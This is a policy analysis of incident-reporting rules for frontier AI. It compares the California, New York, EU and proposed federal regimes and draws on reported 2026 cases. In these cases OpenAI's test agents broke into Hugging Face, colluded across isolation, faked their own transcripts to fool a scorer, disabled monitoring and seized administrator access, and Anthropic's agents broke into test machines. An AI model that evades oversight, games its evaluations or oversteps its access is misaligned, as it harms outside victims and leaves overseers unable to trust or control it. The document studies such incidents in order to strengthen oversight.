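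The break-ins by Anthropic's agents happened on test machines left online by mistake. That mistake would not have kept them from counting as control incidents under the federal guidance, which gives exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" as an example.

The attack of 8 May is the strongest argument for a definition that does not require outside harm. It came two months before other agents entered Hugging Face. Under a mandatory rule based on the federal definition, officials could have learned of the attack in May, if OpenAI had recognised it as significant.

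In the running example of a break-in by xAI's in-house model, xAI would probably not have to report the break-in to California unless the model had also deceived xAI in a way that suggested a risk of catastrophe. If the breach was serious, xAI would have to report it to the EU's AI Office, because it signed the relevant chapter of the EU Code. Under the federal guidance, the break-in would count as a control incident, but xAI could choose whether to report it.

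### Wider triggers

New York's law originally covered a wider range of incidents. According to the National Law Review, the version first signed included events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request. That wording required neither deception nor an injury, so the Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify. An amendment in March 2026 replaced it with California's definition.

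GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover internal use, since their report form includes a question about it. Most internal incidents go unreported because they cause no injury and don't clearly demonstrate a catastrophic risk. Adding "internal use" to the definition would therefore achieve little unless lawmakers also lowered the harm threshold.

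Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, also favour compulsory reports of near misses, because a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome and may reveal what prevented the harm. Their example is a driverless car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. They would leave hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event, to voluntary reports. For example, a badly configured test network is a hazard if no agent has yet found a way out of it.

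Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on what people could learn from a report. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or show a failure of safety or security. Deception and loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but no longer necessary. They argue that because the state reports are so short, the law can require them for many more events and reserve the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures.

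A developer's own safety claims can also determine what must be reported. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a company explain in writing, before it releases a system, why the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would then count as an incident. If xAI had claimed that its model could not leave its test network, it would have to report an escape even if the escape did no damage. This definition adapts to each model, but a company could reduce its reporting burden by making fewer or vaguer claims. Someone would therefore have to check the claims first.

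### What wider triggers would cost

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If there were 1,000 in three months and each report took an analyst two days to assess, the agency would need about 32 full-time analysts, plus more for any near misses. An understaffed agency might overlook a serious case among hundreds of minor ones.

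Requiring less detail about minor events would help more than exempting them. Ziosi and colleagues say California must decide early how to triage information about incidents. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory reports with two voluntary channels, one for events outside the mandate and one for the public. The channel for events outside the mandate would be a useful supplement but could not replace compulsory reports of serious escapes, because developers would choose which ones to disclose.

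Large developers could report near misses in a document they already have to send. California and New York require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Lawmakers could require these summaries to include the number of near misses, which controls failed, and what stopped each one. An agency could then notice if escapes from one kind of test environment were becoming more common, without having to open a separate file for each escape.

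Vague wording is harder to fix, because lawyers can argue about "significant", "serious" and "deceptive" long after a deadline has passed. A drafter can avoid some of these arguments by listing events that engineers can observe. The rule could require a report whenever:

- an agent enters a computer system or account without its owner's permission;
- an agent reaches a network that its operator had closed to it;
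- an agent disables, evades or falsifies monitoring;
- a person or an agent copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation;
- a model under test submits something to a real person or organisation without its operator's approval.

This list would probably cover every row of the table, but also trivial events, such as an agent opening a public web page during a test that was supposed to be offline. The agency could let companies put these in the quarterly count if the agent changed nothing and contacted nobody. The list should also be easy to revise. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency limited power to adjust reporting rules, since some events will become less informative once engineers understand them.

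Lawmakers should also worry that a company can avoid reports by not looking for incidents. Under a wide trigger, Anthropic's searches of its old records would have brought it more paperwork than a less careful competitor would have faced. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If an assessment can create a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

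The reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty alongside it, which may require companies to change how they monitor their models. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI systems alone. A law could require developers to keep transcripts for a fixed period, test their monitors with staged escapes, and have people review a random sample of what the monitors did not flag.

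A very high threshold also makes compliance hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A year without reports could mean that no incident qualified or that companies ignored the law. It would be easier to tell which if companies had to submit regular counts of lesser events, because officials would have reason to question a large developer that reported none.

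### Deadlines and when they start

The state laws and the EU Code set different reporting deadlines, and each has its own rule for when the time starts to run. The text of New York's law appears in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
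| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | It determines that one occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | It becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
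| Later reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Public access | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Subject to the Act's confidentiality rules |

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley identifies New York's 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, as the main difference between the two states' rules. The EU's deadline is shorter for a cyber breach than for a death, presumably because a breach or an infrastructure failure can spread while officials wait, and a quick warning may still limit it.

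OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files on 19 July. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable in all three jurisdictions, and New York's law had already been in force, a report counted from that day would have been due by 22 July in New York, 24 July in the EU and 3 August in California. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, before all three deadlines, so none of them would have brought the news forward.

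Starting the reporting deadline earlier, such as at the alert of 27 June that OpenAI's staff misread, might have made a difference. Under California's wording, the staff had arguably not discovered an incident. New York's wording depends on whether the facts supported a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred, which makes it harder for a company to rely on its own mistaken conclusion. Even so, that one alert may not have been enough to support such a belief.

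New York's text sets the reporting deadline at 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from learning the relevant facts, without saying which applies if the dates differ. A company could learn the facts on Monday, spend three weeks on a legal review and then claim that the 72 hours began with its determination. Drafters can prevent this by adding "whichever comes first".

The 24-hour rule in both states applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If an escaped agent reached a hospital's network but hurt nobody and deceived nobody at its developer, the rule might not apply until a patient was injured. An urgent deadline should depend only on how dangerous the event is.

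The federal guidance is voluntary and sets no binding deadline. In October the White House demanded immediate disclosure, but that demand is of little use to a company's staff unless they know which events require disclosure and which facts they need.

### A short notice followed by a full report

Companies can meet a deadline of one to three days only if the first notice is short. In the xAI example, an engineer notices on Monday morning that an agent has entered another company's network. By Tuesday, xAI would send the agency and the victim a few lines stating the time, the model, the affected system and whether the agent was still active, with the cause marked as unknown. It would send corrections as it learned more, and a full analysis after its engineers had contained the damage.

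Arnold and Llerena support this order when an early report would interfere with stopping the harm. They also think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines. Longer deadlines seem right for the analysis but not for the first notice. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also entered accounts on other companies' services, and it was still notifying the owners. An agency that had received an early notice could have asked other companies to check their logs.

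California and New York require only the short notice. A developer that later learns more "may file an amended report", but the reporting sections do not require it to. If xAI filed a two-sentence description and then discovered that the agent had copied thousands of medical records, it would not have to amend the report. The EU Code requires updates while the incident continues and a final report with a root cause analysis.

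Periodic reports suit events that need no urgent response. METR and other evaluators have argued that such reports also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a model's release. A workable schedule would set a deadline of 24 hours for incidents that may still be harming someone and 72 hours for other serious incidents, with a full report due within 60 days and a summary of near misses every quarter. The 72-hour deadline would match New York's law and the planned federal rule for critical infrastructure, so companies could use the same procedures for all three.

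The full report needs a deadline that doesn't depend on when the company declares the incident over. The EU's 60-day deadline starts running only once the incident is resolved, and a company may take months to finish notifying victims or repairing a test environment. An agreement could require the report 60 days after the first notice, even if some answers are still missing.

### Who gets the report

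Neither state's reporting section requires the developer to tell the victim. If xAI's break-in qualified as a critical safety incident, xAI could report it to California and leave the other company to discover the intrusion itself. Other laws might require notice, for instance where personal data was involved, but a frontier AI law should not depend on them. The federal guidance lists coordinating with affected parties separately from notifying the government, and a binding rule should also make them separate requirements.

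The federal agencies also advise developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. The German website's owner would then have known how to contact OpenAI. California's and New York's agencies must accept reports from the public too, but they can choose whether to review them, whereas they must review reports from developers. This is questionable, since Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The states could at least require their agencies to read any report from an organisation that says an AI agent broke into its systems.

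The official recipient of a report should be able to understand it and act on it. New York is creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California sends reports to its emergency agency, which has experience coordinating disaster response but may not have experience analysing an AI agent's logs. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on national security and warn that a report has little value if it stays in a state agency with limited authority.

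California and New York can both forward critical safety incident reports to other authorities, including federal ones. California's officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cyber security and national security, while New York's office may consider them. Neither law requires the state to forward an urgent report. Arnold and Llerena also criticise some state laws, such as Illinois's, for limiting the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use. Federal officials might be best able to interpret those assessments.

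The US government could get some information through Europe. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to make confidentiality agreements with other countries and then share information under them. This would be a roundabout way for the US government to learn about an American company's model, but it may be useful while the US thresholds remain higher.

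The public can't obtain individual reports through either state's public records law. It will instead get annual summaries with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. New York's protection also covers reports that its office forwards to other agencies. These rules apply to requests from journalists and competitors but not to lawsuits, where a company's own documents may become evidence.

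Keeping a full report confidential should not delay a public warning. If an agent exploited a flaw in common software, thousands of other organisations may need to know about it, but they don't need to know the developer's training methods. The first notice could include a section with the technical details other organisations need to protect themselves, which the agency would be free to pass on.

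### What a useful report contains

California and New York ask for four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. These are enough to record an event but not to judge how worrying it is. In the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, which safeguards were off, and how hard the models were to stop. They also asked about earlier incidents that should have warned the company.

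Dixon and Frase's template, published by CSET, is more complete. It was written for many kinds of AI and is based partly on reports from transport, health care and cyber security. It includes the type of event, the kind and severity of the harm, the contributing factors, technical information, the circumstances, the people involved and the response. The fields below adapt that template to the two-stage report and add several items from Arnold and Llerena's questions.

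| Field | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Incident or near miss; start time; time of discovery | Complete timeline, including earlier warning signs |
| Current state | Whether the agent is still active or harm continues | How staff stopped it and how long that took |
| Model | Name or internal identifier; released or unreleased | Model documentation; which safeguards were off |
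| Setting | Training, test, internal use or public product | Instructions, tools, permissions and test environment |
| Control that failed | Network limit, access rule or monitor, if known | Why it failed and whether other systems share the weakness |
| Harm | Known effects | Severity, duration, number of people exposed, and whether the harm is reversible |
| People affected | Known victims and whether the company has told them | Victims found later and the date of each notice |
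| Traces | Accounts and network addresses the agent used | Full list, for others to check against their logs |
| Cause | "Unknown" is acceptable | Technical causes and human decisions, in separate entries |
| Response | Immediate steps, including preservation of logs | Repairs, repeat tests and conditions for restarting the model |

The field for the failed control is an addition to CSET's template, which is built around harm. The template's seven types of harm include physical, economic and psychological harm, but an agent's escape that damaged nothing would fit none of them. Without the added field, the report might omit the escape.

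The field for traces would help victims who don't know that an AI agent attacked them or, like Hugging Face at first, don't know whose agent it was. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to the company that runs it, and clear rules on which data developers must preserve. If OpenAI had sent an agency the account names and network addresses its agents used, the agency could have circulated them without naming OpenAI or describing the model.

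Dixon and Frase separate technical causes from human and organisational ones, partly to distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. This also helps when a company has a reason to emphasise one cause. Anthropic's July account of its break-ins stressed operational failures. A form with separate entries for each kind of cause would have prompted the company to address the models' behaviour from the start, even if only to write that it did not yet know.

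Some of CSET's components can wait or be left out. An ethical impact assessment using UNESCO or OECD tools would add little to an urgent notice about an agent loose on someone's network. Dixon and Frase prefer a practical form to a sophisticated one because people are more likely to complete it. They suggest a shorter version for the public, describing the event, the AI system and the circumstances. A website owner who finds strange messages from an unknown agent could complete it without knowing which company made the model.

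## Getting candid reports and independent investigations

A developer that knows about an incident still has to decide whether to report it. If it cares only about its own costs, it will report when

*p* × *S* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that someone else discovers the incident, *S* is what the company would lose if caught having kept silent, and *D* is the cost of disclosure. *S* includes any fine, but also lawsuits, lost customers and officials' distrust. *D* includes lawyers' time, bad publicity and any lawsuits that the report itself provokes.

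California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the fine is all xAI would lose by hiding its model's break-in. The expected cost of hiding it would be $100,000 if the chance of discovery were 10%, and $600,000 if it were 60%. A report that led to a single serious lawsuit would probably cost more than either, so the fine alone would rarely persuade xAI to report.

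Now suppose that getting caught would also cost xAI $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that disclosure would cost $5 million. Staying silent would then cost an expected $2.1 million if the chance of discovery were 10%, and $12.6 million if it were 60%. xAI would stay silent in the first case and report in the second, switching when the chance of discovery reached about 24%. The table uses the same invented figures to show what each policy tool changes.

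| Tool | Term it changes | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine raised to $10 million | *S* rises | xAI reports above a 17% chance of discovery | Little effect on incidents that outsiders can't see |
| Whistleblower protection | *p* rises | Enough if it lifts the chance from 10% to 25% | Someone inside must have noticed the incident |
| Log retention | *p* rises, and stays up for longer | The same | Someone has to search the logs |
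| Outside monitors | *p* rises | The same | The company may control what they examine |
| Safe harbour that cuts disclosure costs to $2 million | *D* falls | xAI reports above a 10% chance | It may shield careless companies |

If the chance of discovery is 10%, raising the fine tenfold would not change xAI's decision, but raising the chance to 25% would. Real companies also care about safety and their reputations, so some will report even when they would expect to lose less money by staying silent.

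The inequality applies only to incidents that a company knows about. The AI Incident Database notes that product liability may make it harder for companies to record incidents, and that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. A reporting law should cover those records whatever the company calls them.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

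California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The penalty clause covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under that clause. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what legislators originally passed. The penalty in Illinois's SB 315 may differ from California's, so a drafter should check the enacted text.

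The European Commission can impose much larger fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. In the example above, a fine that size would make reporting worthwhile if the chance of discovery were above 1%.

No fines under these laws for failing to report a frontier AI incident appear to have been made public. New York's law is not yet in force, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, but relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

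Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. His complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement as a separate violation for each person who received it, which could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and either could cost more than the penalties.

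### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees are often the only people outside management who know about an incident. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

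California's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover a contractor, or a network engineer who happened to see an agent on the open internet. California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected crimes, but the engineer would have to decide whether an AI agent's break-in was a crime by the company. A better clause would protect anyone working for the developer, including contractors, who reports a suspected incident in good faith, even if the event turns out to fall below the reporting threshold.

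### How a frank report becomes evidence

A report candid enough to help other developers prevent similar incidents can also help a plaintiff. OpenAI conceded in its August report that it could have acted sooner, and Bonta's complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

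The best evidence against relying on goodwill is in the same complaint, which alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public or grouped several events together. But if the claim is roughly right, compulsory powers uncovered about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

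### Immunity, limits on evidence, or no protection

Lawmakers could give full immunity, so that nobody could sue or fine a developer over an incident it reported on time. Developers would then have much less to lose by reporting candidly. The objection is that if an AI agent wrecked a hospital's network, the hospital would have to pay for the repairs itself because the developer would be immune. Developers would also have less reason to take precautions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a version that gives immunity only in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and separately considers no-fault schemes that compensate victims quickly. Combining the two would give victims such as the hospital a way to recover their losses, but someone would have to fund the compensation and decide who qualified.

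A narrower option is to limit how others can use the report, as Congress did for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Under CIRCIA, whose final rule is still pending, plaintiffs can't obtain a company's incident report, or documents created solely to prepare it, or use them as evidence. They can still use the company's original logs and emails. The objection is that lawyers will fight over which documents were created for the report, and a company could try to protect its whole internal investigation by claiming it was done for that purpose.

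If reports have no legal protection, victims and prosecutors keep all their current rights and the law stays simple. But lawyers will edit each report to reveal as little as possible. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues argued for a safe harbour to address this reluctance to disclose, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Limits on evidence are the best of the three options because victims can still sue and developers can still write frankly about causes. The protection should lapse if the report is late or knowingly false, and it should not cover the basic facts that victims need, such as which systems the agent entered. But it would achieve little if developers fear bad publicity more than lawsuits, so GovAI's recommendation to pilot safe harbours is sensible. There are too few frontier developers for a pilot to produce reliable statistics, but officials could compare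 the protected reports with the same companies' earlier ones.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

The most thorough outside investigation of an AI incident so far happened because OpenAI invited it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own report, released the same day, was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

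The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Earlier accounts had suggested that they were trying to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a flaw that the test's designers estimate affects 30–40% of its target programs.

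Some agents also developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. Investigators found such fakes in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though all the fakes they found were small trials. When the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to trick the automated scorer rather than people. This matters in California, where the duty to report can depend on whether a model deceived its developer.

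No outsider could have learned this from Hugging Face's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public data leaves out an agent's chain of thought, but in this case OpenAI gave the investigators the unredacted chains of thought. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, the second time after the investigators noted that their data was incomplete.

The terms left out most questions about OpenAI itself. OpenAI set the period at 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the agents' first message boards in May. It also excluded 19 July, when agents exploited a flaw in a machine underlying their test environment and went on to gain administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the models, their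 instructions and their behaviour, and not to examine:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to address it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security compromise extended;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs.

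OpenAI addressed some of these points itself. It found, for instance, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures".

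METR is candid about its other constraints. It took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. There was too much material to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also write that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because they would not need an invitation.

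### What the attorneys general can ask

State officials started with the questions METR had agreed not to examine. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation and preserve its records, warning of court sanctions if it did not preserve them. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and California served its own on 30 September. Delaware's justice department has also sent one, a year after it approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers too (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

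Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests and shows how different a compulsory inquiry can be.

| | METR and Redwood | Alabama's subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | OpenAI's invitation | State law on deceptive trade practices |
| Period | 18 days | July 2026, plus any other intrusion by OpenAI's agents |
| People | Conversations with nine researchers | Names of everyone involved, and of everyone who raised safety concerns about testing |
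| Safeguards | Effectiveness out of scope | A detailed description and all related documents |
| Missing records | Investigators estimated the gaps | OpenAI must say who destroyed them, when and why |
| Publication | 91 pages within a month | No duty to publish |

Compulsory powers also have drawbacks. Staff will presumably be more guarded with a prosecutor than they were with METR's researchers. Officials may also lack the skills to interpret thousands of agent transcripts. Alabama's request for the name of everyone who raised a concern could discourage engineers from raising concerns in future, since OpenAI would have to compile the list. The state could instead ask for the complaints with the names removed and invite staff to contact it directly.

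The 15 attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that the testing was safe. Such a pause is reasonable right after a breach. But if the pause lasted, OpenAI and any government relying on its results would know less about what its models could do.

### GovAI's proposals for investigations

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither the state laws nor the EU's rules now require. The Hugging Face case suggests that the investigator, not the company, should choose the period to examine, from the first warning sign until the company has regained control. The investigation should cover managers' decisions as well as the agents' behaviour. METR's own standard for such inquiries includes which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,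 METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but the agreed scope at OpenAI excluded how effective they were. The company could still ask for redactions, and a regulator would settle disputes.

"Sufficiently serious" needs a definition, because few people can do this work. Three investigators spent six days on site examining one incident and still had to delegate much of the reading to AI. An agency might fully investigate only cases where an agent entered an outsider's systems or took control of the developer's own, and ask for a written analysis of the rest.

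Better attribution would make a company's silence riskier, because a victim could tell whose agent had broken in. For example, developers could route all their test agents' traffic through addresses registered to them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran code on a machine belonging to another company's customer, so their traffic would have appeared to come from that machine. Attribution therefore can't replace reporting by the developer.

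Preserving data is the cheapest of the proposals and perhaps the most urgent. METR's transcripts had gaps, partly because agents' containers had reset, and lacked exact times for individual actions. When OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, agents had already obtained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks the agents probably had not altered the record, but couldn't rule it out. Developers should therefore send logs in real time to storage that the agents cannot change. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October already recommends tamper-resistant logs, but the guidance is voluntary.

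Storing the records would cost little. If 50,000 test agents each produced ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the text would take up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping customers' conversations raises privacy problems, so a rule could begin by requiring developers to keep records of tests and internal use for at least a year.

GovAI's last proposal is that developers plan repairs, someone checks them, and the lessons reach the whole industry. OpenAI's experience shows why repairs need checking, since it quickly restarted its tests in early July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. After a serious incident, a regulator could require a successful repeat test before the company restarts the model. After a less serious one, the company could restart at once and submit its repair plan later, because a long approval process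 would give it another reason not to report.

### Signs that a regime is failing

A low number of reports is a bad sign if other evidence suggests many incidents. An agency can compare the number it receives with companies' internal counts, victims' complaints and investigators' findings, as California's lawyers did with the figures of 80 and 27. A rise in reports during the first year or two may simply mean that companies have started looking for incidents.

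Lateness is easier to measure. The agency should record delays in detecting an incident, which suggest poor monitoring, separately from delays in reporting it, which suggest the company hesitated to disclose it. It should also track how often a victim or a journalist reports an incident before the developer does.

Thin reports meet the deadline but contain too little to learn from. One warning sign is a final report that still gives the cause as unknown, or as a "misconfiguration" with no explanation of why nobody caught it. Another is nearly identical wording in reports on different incidents, which probably means lawyers wrote them from a template.

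The worst sign is that nothing changes after incidents are reported. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and investigators have reported similar boards among other companies' agents. If reports a year from now describe agents at several developers coordinating through another shared software cache, the earlier reports will have reached the agency but not the engineers who could have closed the cache.

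## Where to put the duty: an agreement, a state law or a national law

An agency can't watch for these signs unless developers have to send it reports. That duty could go in a testing agreement, a government contract, a state or national law, or an agreement between governments.

| Where the duty sits | Speed | Developers who do not sign | Power to compel | Recipient's expertise | Ease of revision |
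|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | Weeks or months | Not covered | None | High: testers know the models | Easy, in either direction |
| Government purchasing | Next contract or renewal | Covered only if they sell to the government | Contract remedies | Depends on the buyer | At each renewal |
| State law | One legislative session | Covered | Fines and lawsuits | Limited so far | Fairly easy |
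| National statute | Probably years | Covered | Fines, lawsuits and perhaps orders | Potentially the highest | Hard, unless an agency can adjust the details |
| International arrangement | Years | Covered only through national laws | None by itself | Varies by country | Very hard |

Adding a clause to the agreements is the fastest option. CAISI has already renegotiated its older agreements once, and a clause on incident reporting would need only two signatures per developer. But if xAI objected to the clause, it could leave the agreement, and CAISI would lose early access to xAI's models as well as the incident reports.

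Purchasing gives officials more leverage, because a company that wants defence work will find it hard to refuse a reporting condition. The Pentagon's acquisition rules have long required contractors to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects its data. A similar condition for AI would have to cover the developer's whole business, because an ordinary contract covers only the product the government buys and so would exclude a model that xAI uses only in-house.

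State law covers developers that have signed no agreement, and states can revise it quickly. New York rewrote its definition of an incident before its law had taken effect. A national law can do more, since a federal agency could combine the reports with classified intelligence, but it can be slow to implement. The 2022 cyber reporting law still has no final rule. An international arrangement is the slowest of the five options, though it could require governments to share warnings that now stay within one country.

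### The proposals and where they stand

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the narrowest federal bill in June 2026. According to his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the Commerce Department would designate the models covered, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Developers would also have to report evidence of some capabilities, such as a model's ability to speed up AI development by itself. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. The announcement does not mention a duty to test models.

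The same month, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four categories of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement from two of them. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The 72 hours would start when the developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which avoids the ambiguity in New York's wording. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could require more details by regulation. But the bill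 does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a model that filled in the wrong web form was never out of control.

The July bill would require outside assessment but no government test. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules after the Hugging Face breach.

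*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three competing bills that existed by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public use.

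OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would turn the state laws into a federal one and add a compulsory test by CAISI before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the test wasn't finished by a deadline. The blueprint also includes a purchasing condition, but Khan notes that it depends on evaluation methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. A purchasing condition limited to incident reports would avoid this problem, because a company can report a break-in without an agreed measure of dangerous capabilities.

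In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Such monitoring would address the time before anyone noticed an incident, which was the largest part of the delay in the 2026 cases.

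Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for legally mandated government testing of the most advanced models before release and would require developers to report defined critical incidents. Near misses and warning signs would go through a separate, protected channel. The call for compulsory testing goes beyond the voluntary testing agreement that Microsoft signed with CAISI in May.

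The table lists what each proposal would require. A dash means that the accounts cited here do not settle the point.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Testing | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | None mentioned | Within 7 days |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act followed it | — | Within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | House bill H.R. 9925; Trahan has revised it | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | Within 72 hours |
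| FRONTIER Act, revised | New bill, without Obernolte | Private verifiers | — |
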